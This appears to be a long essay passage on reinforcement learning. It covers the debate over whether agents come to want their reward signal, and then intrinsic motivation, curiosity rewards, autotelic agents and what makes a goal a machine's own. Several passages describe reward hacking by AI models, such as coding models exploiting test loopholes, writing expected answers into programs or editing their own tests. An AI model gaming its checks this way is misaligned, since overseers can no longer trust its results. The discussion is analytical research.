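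What the agent learns first partly determines whether it comes to desire the signal itself. The demon responds to the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the actual reward and the reward the agent expected. Suppose the robot has learned that a cup in the bin brings a point and only later discovers the counter. Its predictions are already correct, so the error is zero and the counter gains no value of its own. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". A child learns early that candy is rewarding and finds out years later about the brain signals involved, but this does not make the child want the signals.

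The protection can fail if the robot bumps the test button and gets a point it did not expect. The error is then positive, and some of the credit may go to the counter. The robot's reward model may also predict the extra point before anyone presses the button, if it has learned Cohen's proximal hypothesis (points come from the counter) rather than the distal one (points come from cups). We can't tell which hypothesis an agent has learned just from knowing that it plans.

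People can agree about the code of DeepMind's AlphaZero and still disagree about its motives. AlphaZero plays Go and other board games using a network that evaluates positions and a search that tries out sequences of moves and corrects the network's evaluations. Turner's critics hold that the whole system pursues reward, since with enough search it would follow every line of play to the end and count only wins and losses. Programs of this kind also give up territory when they are ahead if this makes the win more certain.

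Turner replies that in practice the program's choices depend mostly on its learned judgements, which may favour something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He agrees that a search that scored every outcome with the reward function itself would pursue reward. Go is a bad test of the disagreement because the simulated game contains no reward counter that could malfunction, so winning and receiving the reward for winning are the same event in every line of play the program can consider.

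Turner's own test case separates them better. An agent has always received 1 point for collecting raspberries, and it now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. Turner argues that a far-sighted agent could choose to stay out, because getting the blueberry would turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries and collects fewer raspberries. Jacob Cannell replies that an agent able to foresee how the 100 points would change it could also foresee the 100 points. He would bet that EfficientZero, an existing model-based program, would go for the blueberry.

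Cannell is right about a planner that scores its plans by predicted reward, but Turner has in mind one that scores them by raspberries. Both agents are possible, and the exchange does not establish which one training tends to produce.

### Planners that model-free training can build

A model-free method can also train a network that plans, so the restriction Turner added in 2023 protects his argument less than it seems to. Critics of the essay illustrate this with two levers, where the left one gives a point and the right one gives nothing. A simple network with no inputs, trained by the update above, learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then ends the training and switches which lever gives the point, the network keeps pulling the left one forever out of habit, because points no longer affect it.

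Now suppose the experimenter trains a network that has a memory, swaps the levers many times during training, and feeds in the rewards from recent pulls. After training ends and the parameters stop changing, this network still responds to a swap. It pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and switches to the other. The training update was the same for both networks, but the second also receives reward as an input and uses it to work out which lever produces reward. Cohen's imagined player of unfamiliar video games, which has to read the score to discover what counts as success, would need a similar ability.

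Changing levers does not prove that the network plans, because a fixed rule to switch after five failures would produce the same behaviour with much less computation. But in more varied tasks a fixed rule may fail where planning succeeds, and training would then favour planning. A training algorithm can produce abilities that it lacks itself, just as evolution, which cannot plan, produced people who can deliberately try to win at Go.

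### Whether training would select for wanting reward

Christiano thinks training will tend to produce agents that seek reward even if they start out wanting something else. Reward never matches the intended task perfectly. An agent that understands its situation and does whatever it expects to score well will therefore outscore one that tries to do the task, and training will gradually favour the higher scorer. Lukas Finnveden adds that small mismatches may be everywhere, since an agent graded by people can almost always score slightly higher by working out what will impress them.

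Turner answers that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If a maze agent scores only at the exit, and the exit is the only red object, then training selects equally for seeking reward, exits and red things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a real case of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level learned to run right.

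The answer works only while reward coincides with the things that usually accompany it. Christiano is discussing cases in which they diverge during training, and training then no longer selects equally for pursuing one or the other. If a coding model's tests have a loophole, a model that exploits it scores higher than one that writes good code. But this favours exploiting the loophole, which a model can do out of habit as well as from a desire for reward.

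Byrnes defends Turner's view on different grounds. Reward might track the task closely at first, so that the agent comes to want to do the task. Once the agent understands its training, it might avoid situations that would change what it wants. Other features of training, such as penalties on complicated solutions, could also favour an agent that wants to do the task, even if it gets slightly less reward. Byrnes thinks it is generally hard to predict whether an agent will end up wanting to do the task, wanting reward, or both.

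Christiano also asks why Turner's reasoning wouldn't show that GPT-3, an early large language model, could never have learned to use the meanings of words, since it started without any grasp of them. Turner replies that predicting text provides an exact correction for every word, while reinforcement learning only scores what the agent happened to do. A maze agent also has to tell exits from walls to succeed, but it doesn't have to represent the place in computer memory where its reward is stored.

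### Actions the learner never tries

Some textbook methods are proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume very thorough exploration. If they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine highly rewarding would eventually cross the world to get it. Real agents cannot try everything, and a robot that did would soon damage itself, for example by driving down the stairs. So the proofs do not show that a real agent will end up wireheading.

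Wei Dai suggests a less luck-dependent way that an agent could come to seek reward. A curious agent that receives its reward as an input might notice the number, see that it depends on its own behaviour, and wonder whether to try to increase it. Even if it decided not to at first, a slightly different agent that did try would earn more, so training should push the first agent towards trying. Pope replies that the update can strengthen only what the agent has done, so if it never tries to raise the number, nothing pushes it towards trying.

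The formula supports Pope about actions with no chance of occurring, but a small chance can be enough for reward to make an action dominant. Suppose the robot's preference is 7 for collecting litter and 0 for pressing the test button, so it presses the button about once in 1,100 choices. If one press brings 10 points, with a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0, the preference for litter falls to about −3 and the preference for the button rises to about 10. The robot now presses the button more than 99.99% of the time. Real training uses much smaller steps and would need more presses, but each press would still shift the preferences toward the button.

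Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do, just as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. This is sensible, but it makes his prediction depend on what the agent encounters in training and in what order, which developers cannot always control. For example, a coding agent that can edit its own tests already has a way to raise its own reward.

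Developers also select among training methods, keeping those that produce high-scoring agents. Over the years, this could lead them to methods that build reward-seekers, even if no single update favours wanting reward. Turner thinks this pressure is probably too weak. A commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who had already described such selection in 2019 and held that rewards guide training and are not a source of value to the agents it produces.

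### How much of the claim survives

Turner wrote that deep reinforcement learning agents "will not" come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Byrnes would have written that they won't *necessarily* try to maximize it, and the mathematics supports only this weaker wording. A policy-gradient update changes a policy in proportion to reward without giving it any representation of reward or preference for it. The algorithm alone therefore does not imply that an agent will want reward, and predicting that a particular system will want it requires further evidence, such as how that system plans or what it tried in training. But the same update can train a network that represents reward and uses it to choose actions, so the mathematics does not rule out an agent that wants reward.

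Turner has since moved some way towards this position. In 2025 he acknowledged that his reply about the blue wall had overlooked language models. A model that has read about reinforcement learning, graders and test scores can have thoughts about reward before it receives any, and training may then strengthen those thoughts. He now regards the question as an empirical one.

Turner does not think that reward hacking settles whether models want reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he objects that people use the term both for finding an unintended way to score well, as when a coding model writes the expected answers into its program, and for choosing an action because it brings reward. The first can happen without the second. Turner added that researchers had no experimental data on models that sought reward without tampering with it. Højmark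 and colleagues have since designed experiments to detect this motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes early signs of motives that resemble it, but warns that a model could just as plausibly care about something close to reward.

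## The view that an intrinsically motivated learner has goals of its own

Turner and his critics disagree about what goals a learner acquires when someone else supplies its reward. Other researchers propose that the agent supply its own. Newborns wave their arms about and small children empty cupboards, and *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) notes that extrinsic reward does not easily explain such behaviour. On this view, a machine with a similar kind of motivation would have goals of its own, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has only its designer's. Whether that is right depends on how these agents work, which varies a good deal.

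### How an agent can compute its own reward

Many systems add the two kinds of reward together:

reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β (beta) sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Researchers usually add intrinsic reward because outside reward can be too rare to learn from. A robot arm that earns a point only after a long sequence of correct movements, for example, will almost never earn one by moving at random. Intrinsic reward gives it something to learn from until it does. There are four main ways to compute intrinsic reward.

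**Prediction error.** The agent learns to predict its next observation from its current observation and its action. The reward is the size of its mistake:

intrinsic reward = (actual observation − predicted observation)²

For a camera image, the program averages this over the pixels.

**Novelty.** The program counts the number of times n that the agent has been in its present situation and pays less each time:

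intrinsic reward = 1/√n

The reward is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting fails with camera images because two images are almost never identical. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replaced the count with two neural networks. The first has fixed random parameters and turns each image into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the agent has seen. Its error is small for familiar images and large for unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as the reward.

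**Improvement in prediction.** Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, rewards the agent for learning and not for being wrong:

intrinsic reward = error of the old model − error of the new model

The old model is the agent's model of the world before its latest round of learning, and the new model is the one after. The program tests both on the same data, which includes the latest observation. Schmidhuber compares this agent to a baby, who soon loses interest in things it understands well and in things it cannot understand at all. He also argues that the same drive accounts for science, art, music and jokes, but the formula can be useful without this much larger claim.

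**Empowerment.** An agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry to its later observations:

empowerment = the maximum of H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which action the agent will take. H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only the observation S that follows. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Suppose the litter robot faces four doors to four different rooms. If it chooses each door equally often, H(A) is 2 bits. Anyone who sees the room it ends up in knows which door it took, so H(A | S) is zero and the robot's empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, the robot can produce only three distinguishable results, and the maximum falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In a locked closet, where every action leaves the robot facing the same wall, its empowerment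 is zero, so a robot rewarded for empowerment would learn to avoid closets.

### The noisy television

These formulas can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a television in the lobby shows random black and white dots, and a poster opposite it has a fixed pattern of dots, also half black and half white. Black counts as 0 and white as 1. The robot starts by predicting black everywhere. Each time it looks, it moves its prediction for each dot halfway towards the best possible one. The best prediction is the dot's real colour for the poster and 0.5 for the television, because each dot on the television is equally likely to be black or white.

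| Looks so far | Television: average error | Television: improvement | Poster: average error | Poster: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.266 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.251 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Very many | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error gets 0.25 every time it looks at the television, however long it watches, but soon gets no reward from the poster, so it will learn to sit in front of the television. A robot rewarded for improving its predictions gets a little reward from the television while it is finding out that the dots are unpredictable, and then none. It gets more from the poster until that reward also runs out, and then it has a reason to move on.

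Counting visits does not solve the problem. A screen with only 100 dots can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so almost every picture is new and earns the full reward. Empowerment does better because the dots, which the robot cannot affect, carry no information about what it did.

An agent can also learn where to look for improvement. Schmidhuber imagines a world of red boxes, each containing a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, which contain only noise. The agent can learn that opening red boxes leads to progress, so its policy becomes to open the next unopened red box, even though it has never seen what is inside.

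### The playroom experiment

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Singh, Barto and Chentanez tested whether intrinsic reward could help an agent build up skills. Their simulated playroom held a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks and a toy monkey. The agent had an eye, a hand and a marker that it could move around the room. When its eye and hand were both on an object, it could use the object, for example by flicking the switch or kicking the ball towards the marker. Pressing the blue block started music and pressing the red one stopped it, but both blocks looked grey in the dark. The bell rang when the ball hit it. The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was playing.

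Making the monkey cry out took 14 steps. The agent had to turn on the light so it could find the blue block, then start the music, turn the light off again, put the marker on the bell and kick the ball. An agent that acts at random will rarely do all this in the right order.

The designers specified that changes in light and sound were *salient*, meaning interesting enough to earn intrinsic reward. The reward for a salient event depended on how unexpected it was:

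intrinsic reward = τ × (1 − P(event))

P(event) is the probability of the event under the agent's learned model, and τ (tau) is a constant. With τ at 1, the agent received a reward of 1 when the light first came on unexpectedly. Once its model predicted the light with a probability of 0.9, the reward was only 0.1.

The first time each salient event happened, the program also created a skill for causing it. The skill succeeded if the event occurred, and its training did not use the intrinsic reward, which affected only what the agent chose to do next. The reward led the agent to repeat whatever had surprised it, which gave the skill practice. As the skill and the predictions improved, the reward faded and the agent moved on, which Singh and colleagues describe as getting bored.

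The agent learned early to turn the light on and off. It kept using the switch after the light had stopped giving much reward, because it needed the light to reach the music and the monkey. Once it had the simpler skills, it learned the harder ones quickly.

Singh and colleagues then offered extrinsic reward for making the monkey cry out. They compared an agent that received only this reward with one that also received intrinsic reward. Both started with no knowledge of the task. Over 100 repetitions, the agent with both rewards took clearly fewer steps, on average, to get from one extrinsic reward to the next.

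This is good evidence that intrinsic reward can help an agent learn a difficult task, at least in a toy world. Singh and colleagues accept that surprise alone cannot explain much of what makes exploration interesting. Their formula also bases reward on error rather than improvement, so a bell that rang at random half the time would keep producing a reward of about half of τ. The skills may be the more interesting result for the question of goals, because each has its own standard of success, such as "the light is on", which differs from both the extrinsic and the intrinsic reward.

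### Playing games out of curiosity alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents without extrinsic reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari video games. Prediction error was the only reward. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent that learns to avoid that signal can score well in some games without exploring.

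In 75% of the Atari games, one version of the curious agent still scored more points than an agent acting at random. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent learns to stay alive. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When two curious agents played each other at Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game program.

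These agents may have scored highly without adopting winning as a goal. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. In games where a higher score doesn't go along with more novelty, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than the random one.

They also tested a curiosity bonus in a maze of nine rooms. An agent that earned a point only for reaching the last room never found it, but with the bonus it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then added the noisy television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the last room consistently. Later that year, the random-network method did well at Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The best agent often found 22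 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one agent that received no game score found 21.

Much of the work since then has been about noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. They return to Schmidhuber's reward for improvement, which had required a lot of computation. To avoid keeping the old model and running it again, they train a second network to predict how large its error would have been, then subtract the new model's error from that prediction.

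In one test, the agent had to drive a car around a small valley. The researchers gave the agent an extra action that froze the car and showed random numbers. They then measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each method explored.

| Source of intrinsic reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
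| Error at copying a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |

The method that rewards improvement lost the least performance to noise, but it was not the best method without noise. Hou and colleagues also report that it scored in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while the random-network method needed 50 million.

Other researchers have invented new intrinsic rewards. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) simulate agents that earn reward for understanding, imitating, influencing and anticipating each other. Some developers now train language models on signals that the models produce themselves.

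### Agents that set their own goals

A curious agent can drift towards whatever its model predicts badly without representing a goal, meaning a result that it is trying to bring about. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) therefore separate rewards for gaining knowledge, such as prediction error, from rewards for achieving goals that the agent sets itself. They call an agent that pursues its own goals in this way *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end".

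A goal in their framework consists of a compact description and an *achievement function* that measures progress towards what the description specifies. If the litter robot spent its nights practising with cups, it would learn as follows.

1. **It generates a goal.** The description might be the coordinates of a spot on a shelf. The achievement function gives 1 if a cup ends up within five centimetres of that spot and 0 otherwise.
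2. **It tries to reach the goal.** The policy receives the description as an input, along with the camera image, so the same policy can behave differently for different goals.
3. **It judges the result.** The robot computes its own reward with the achievement function. If the cup landed on a chair, the attempt failed, but the robot can reuse it as a successful example of putting a cup on a chair.
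4. **It learns.** Training adjusts the policy. In more advanced agents, it also changes how the agent describes goals and measures success.
5. **It chooses what to practise next.** Simple agents pick goals at random, while others prefer goals that are new or moderately difficult, or goals on which they are making progress.

One system that Colas and colleagues describe ranks groups of goals by

value = (1 − success rate) × learning progress

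Learning progress here is the size of the recent change in the success rate. A change in either direction counts, so the agent will also return to something it has started to forget. Suppose the robot has these recent records:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cup along the floor | 95% | 96% | 0.0004 |
| Put a cup on a shelf | 30% | 50% | 0.10 |
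| Get a cup from a locked room | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Balance a cup in a gusty doorway | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The robot would practise with the shelf. The doorway is another version of the noisy television, because the robot succeeds there half the time by luck and cannot improve. A rule that favoured goals of medium difficulty would keep the robot at the doorway. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) point out in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* that choosing goals lets an agent build its own curriculum, moving from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered everything it can.

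These agents vary in how much they decide for themselves. Colas and colleagues count any agent that selects its own goals as autotelic, even if engineers wrote the goal descriptions, the range of allowed goals and the achievement functions. In most of the systems they review, engineers wrote at least some of these.

A few agents learn their own achievement functions. In one method, related to empowerment, the agent picks a numbered skill and acts, while a second network learns to guess the number from the places the agent visits. The agent earns reward when the guess is right. Skill 7 starts with no meaning at all, but it comes to stand for something recognizable, such as going to the far corner. The method maximizes

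H(Z) − H(Z | S)

where Z is the skill and S is where the agent ends up. The first term favours a wide variety of skills, and the second favours skills that an observer can tell apart.

Agents that learn their goals from experience usually cannot set goals very different from what they have already seen. Children can, and Colas and colleagues describe a program called IMAGINE that is designed to do the same by recombining words. In this way, a robot that had practised putting cups on shelves and newspapers in bins could set itself the goal of putting a newspaper on a shelf, even if it had never seen one there.

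### The case for a difference in kind

Colas and colleagues borrow a definition from psychology, in which a goal is a representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. An autotelic agent fits this definition better than the simple policy-gradient learner because its policy receives a description of the goal. If the description changes from the shelf to the chair, the robot's behaviour changes at once, with no further training. This is a good reason to say that the robot is trying to put the cup on the shelf.

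However, the policy would work the same way if an engineer typed in the description. The robot is autotelic because it selects the description itself, but whether it counts as doing so can depend on where someone draws the boundary of the agent. At the start of each game, the program Agent57 chooses how to weigh intrinsic reward against extrinsic reward. Its developers presented this mechanism as independent of the agent. Colas and colleagues note that if we count the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic. Redrawing the boundary does not change how the program runs, so it cannot by itself make an outside goal the program's own.

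Lieberman (2020), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems*, offers a more demanding test by distinguishing systems that can only work towards goals they are given from systems that have internal goals and can work out whether and how an outside goal fits with them. Lieberman places reinforcement learners in the first group because the reward signal is their only motivation. He compares them to organizations that rely entirely on incentives, which he thinks become rigid or dictatorial. Engaging people's internal motivation is somewhat less efficient but can lead to invention.

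Suppose the manager tells the litter robot to clear the top floor while the robot is trying to learn the layout of the building. A robot of Lieberman's second kind might notice that an unexplored staircase serves both goals, or that the order conflicts with its own goal. Adding a curiosity bonus to the reward can make the staircase more attractive, but it does not give the robot this ability, because the combined reward does not require the robot to represent the two goals separately and compare them. Lieberman's test is therefore stricter than the definition of an autotelic agent, and the playroom agent and the curious game players do not pass it.

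Lieberman also argues that reinforcement learners cannot explain themselves, because they cannot put an explanation in terms of their own goals or their users'. That was a fair criticism of game-playing programs in 2020. Language models trained partly by reinforcement learning now give such explanations, though an explanation may not match what produced the behaviour. An agent can also explain an action by a goal wherever the goal came from, as when an employee says she is filing a report because her manager needs it.

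Georgeon, Marshall and Gay (2012), in *Interactional Motivation in artificial systems*, distinguish *interactional motivation* from ordinary reward by what the designer attaches value to. A designer who wants an agent to seek food would ordinarily reward states of the world in which the agent reaches food, and so has to define what counts as food. With interactional motivation, the designer attaches a value, called a *valence*, to an interaction, which is an action together with its result. *Interactional motivation in agents and robots*, part of the IDEAL online course on developmental learning, gives the example of biting something and tasting good food. The agent prefers this interaction, but nobody has told it which things are edible. It can find that out for itself and may discover foods that the designer never thought of.

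The IDEAL Course's companion lesson, *Implementation of interactional motivation*, includes a very small program with two interactions, whose valences are −1 and +1. The program begins with the first. The negative valence puts it in a mood labelled "pained", which makes it switch to the second interaction and stay with it. The program has no description of a goal and no model of the world.

*Artificial Interactionism* (2022), which Georgeon co-wrote, describes a richer example with simulated sharks. A shark can push itself forward, left or right. The possible results include eating and touching another shark, which have positive valences, bumping into a block, which has a negative one, and seeing a coloured object get closer. The sharks learn that violet tiles are edible and solid blocks are not, and begin to approach the tiles and avoid the blocks. They can also remember a tile that has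 gone out of view. A person can lure a shark somewhere by leaving food there, but cannot give it a destination directly.

Georgeon and colleagues consider this a form of self-motivation, because the agent acts for the sake of the interaction and the designer defines its motivation without referring to states of the world. But reinforcement learning does not require rewards to depend on states of the world. In the theorem about the reward hypothesis, the reward for each step depends on an action and an observation, which makes it very similar to a valence. The litter robot's counter could also count as an interactional design, since it rewards the act of dropping something into the bin and registering it there.

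Intrinsic motivation still differs from outside reward in how much the designer has to specify. The shark's designer chose its tastes and left it to work out what satisfies them, so the shark can end up pursuing objects that nobody selected. The drawback is that a designer who cannot specify a goal state will find it hard to give the agent a particular job. *Artificial Interactionism* accepts that such agents may not win games and suggests that they might make interesting companions.

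### Choosing subgoals and choosing final ends

Advocates of this view are right that some agents choose goals, but a goal can be a means to something else. The playroom agent turned on the light to find the blue block. Colas and colleagues also describe systems in which a high-level policy sets a series of goals for a low-level one to earn more of a higher-level reward. A robot of this kind might decide to go first to the lift, then to the canteen and then to the bin, all in order to pick up litter. Almost any capable planner chooses such subgoals, including one whose final goal comes entirely from its designer.

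The autotelic robot is a harder case. It does not put the cup on the shelf in order to pick up litter, and during each attempt its policy has no goal beyond getting the cup there. But the robot was given that goal by a rule that favours whatever it is getting better at. Once its success rate stops changing, it switches to practising something else. Learning progress therefore determines which goals the robot takes up and how long it keeps them.

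*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* arranges motivation in a similar hierarchy. The objective, which the intrinsic reward expresses, is at the top, above drives, goals and extrinsic reward. An agent can have great freedom at the lower levels but no choice of objective. The sharks decide which tile to approach but not whether to like eating, and Schmidhuber's agent decides which box to open but not whether to value improvement.

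The fifth premise of the argument about machine goals was that an agent that generates its own motivation chooses its own standard of success. This is false of the curious agents, which compute their own reward but with a formula they did not choose. It is partly true of autotelic agents, which choose a standard for each attempt and in some cases learn how to measure it. None of the agents described here chooses its rule for selecting goals. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, also find no hard and fast features that distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward signals. But animals and people do not fully choose what motivates them either, since an animal does not choose to be thirsty and a person who takes up chess does not choose whether it will become boring.

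## What would make a goal the machine's own

Suppose a curious robot has the same body and learning program as the litter robot, but gets a reward only when it gets better at predicting what its camera will show. Anyone who thinks that only the curious robot has goals of its own needs a test that the curious robot passes and the litter robot fails. The test could plausibly depend on any of four things: where the reward comes from, who wrote the reward function, whether the robot's own learning gave it a goal, or whether the robot can change what it ultimately pursues.

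### Where the reward is computed

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning puts the *critic*, the part that turns events into a reward signal, in the environment. This makes all reward look external. Barto redraws the diagram by splitting the environment in two. For a litter-collecting robot, the external environment contains the building, the people and the litter, and the internal environment contains the robot's sensors, motors, memory and critic. Barto calls the internal environment and the learning component together the organism, meaning the whole robot or animal.

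1. A sensor in the internal environment registers the cup.
2. The critic, also in the internal environment, turns the sensor reading into a reward signal of 1.
3. The learning component receives the signal and a description of the robot's current state. It adjusts its estimates and makes a decision, such as to turn left.
4. The motors turn the decision into movement, as muscles do in an animal.

The curious robot differs only in its critic's calculation. Both robots, like animals, compute their reward inside the body but outside the learning component. An animal's reward signal can come from a pat on the head, a drink of water if the animal is thirsty, or a memory, without any outside event.

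A reward doesn't seem to need an internal trigger to be the robot's own, since a curious robot needs something outside itself to be curious about. Likewise, in 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward. Conversely, food is an outside reward, but how rewarding it is depends on how full the animal already is.

The curious robot's reward depends on its memory, unlike the litter robot's. However, an engineer could easily reprogram the litter counter to give fewer points for kinds of litter the robot remembers collecting. The litter robot's reward would then depend on its memory too, but this would hardly make the engineer's goal the robot's own.

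Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that meets four conditions, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice by the observer. They call these choices a *reference frame*.

| Condition | What the observer chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What counts as part of the system | A stick could count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings |
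| It is the source of its actions | Which variables to include in a causal model | The same system can count as an agent under one choice of variables and not under another |
| It has a goal | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20° |
| It adapts its behaviour | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but always the same way to the same input |

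Any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that gives zero for everything, because no action is then better than any other. Working out a system's goal from its behaviour therefore requires a further assumption. Abel and colleagues mention the option of choosing the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does.

The claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary seems too strong. If a robot plans its routes, assuming that it has the goal of collecting litter lets us predict that it will look for another route when someone locks a door. Assuming that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill lets us predict nothing that physics doesn't already. But the location test does depend on where we draw the boundary. If we draw it around the whole body, both robots compute their reward inside it, and if we draw it around the learning component, neither does. The test distinguishes the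 robots only if we draw the boundary in a different place for each.

### Who wrote the reward function

Engineers wrote the reward functions of both robots, so the origin test doesn't separate them either. Animals might seem different, since no engineer wrote theirs. In 2010, six years after the playroom experiment, Singh and colleagues developed a way to study where such rewards come from. They define the best reward function for an agent as the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

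best reward function = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here r is a reward function, and h is the history of everything the agent observes and does in its lifetime while learning from r. F(h) is the fitness of that history, which stands in for reproductive success. E is the average over the environments the agent might be in and the chance events within them.

This involves one search inside another. During its lifetime, the agent searches for good behaviour in its own environment. The outer search compares reward functions over many lifetimes, so it can capture what stays the same from one environment to the next. An obvious candidate is the *fitness-based* reward function, which rewards exactly what F counts. If F counts meals, it rewards only eating. Singh and colleagues tested in two experiments whether other reward functions could do better.

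The first experiment put a simulated animal in a grid of 36 squares, which walls divided into four rooms. Two of the four outer corners held boxes, whose positions varied between lifetimes. The animal could move, open a box or eat. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it in the step right after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the animal ate.

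In one version, the animal lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions based on the animal's hunger and the state of the boxes. The table gives the best ones.

| Situation | Food throughout: best overall | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food later: best overall | Food later: best fitness-based |
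|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

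The best reward functions favoured opening boxes as well as eating. When food came later, a hungry animal lost 0.01 for opening a box and 0.05 for anything else, so it learned to play with the empty boxes. By the time food appeared, it knew how to reach the boxes. It also ran back and forth between the two boxes, which took less time on average than waiting for one to close. An animal with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed by one box and ate less over its lifetime. Some other reward functions made the animal open boxes even more often, but it then neglected to eat.

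In the second experiment, a simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. Each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when it was on the worm's square. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird planned its moves using a learned model of the world, but the model could not keep track of where the bird had already looked, and it wrongly predicted worms in places where the bird had found them before.

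The candidate reward functions had two parts:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part rewards variety because it is 0 when c is 1 and 0.9 when c is 10.

| Reward function | Weight on eating (a) | Weight on variety (b) | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
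| No reward, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, and did far worse than one that moved at random. The most successful bird got most of its reward for doing things it hadn't done recently, although variety didn't count toward its fitness.

Rewards like these make up for an agent's limitations. In the first experiment, an animal that lived long enough in an unchanging world could have learned the best behaviour from a reward given only for eating. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. If people fully understood how the world works, then in evolutionary terms it would be best for them to want only descendants. Since they don't, it helps if they also want food and sex.

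Based on these results, Barto, Singh and Lewis hold that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. What we call extrinsic rewards are tied fairly directly to evolutionary success, while intrinsic rewards are tied to it less directly and less certainly. Eating is near the extrinsic end and childhood play is near the intrinsic end. Even sex only predicts evolutionary success and does not guarantee it. Barto compares the two kinds of reward to applied and basic research, which can be hard to tell apart by watching someone work in the laboratory.

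The evidence suggests that exploration is a basic reward, like food, and not something animals learn to like only because it leads to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that connection. Learned rewards also lose their power when they stop coming with the original reward, but exploration stays rewarding even when it doesn't lead to food.

Where a reward falls on the continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic depends on what counts as success. If the building manager wants clean floors, litter points are closely connected to success, and the curiosity reward, which the robot gets for improving its predictions, is only distantly connected. If she wants an accurate map of the building, the curiosity reward is closely connected to success and litter points hardly matter. The same curious robot could therefore have an intrinsic reward in one building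 and a fairly extrinsic one in another, without any change to its program. This is a difficulty for the idea that intrinsic reward makes a goal the robot's own.

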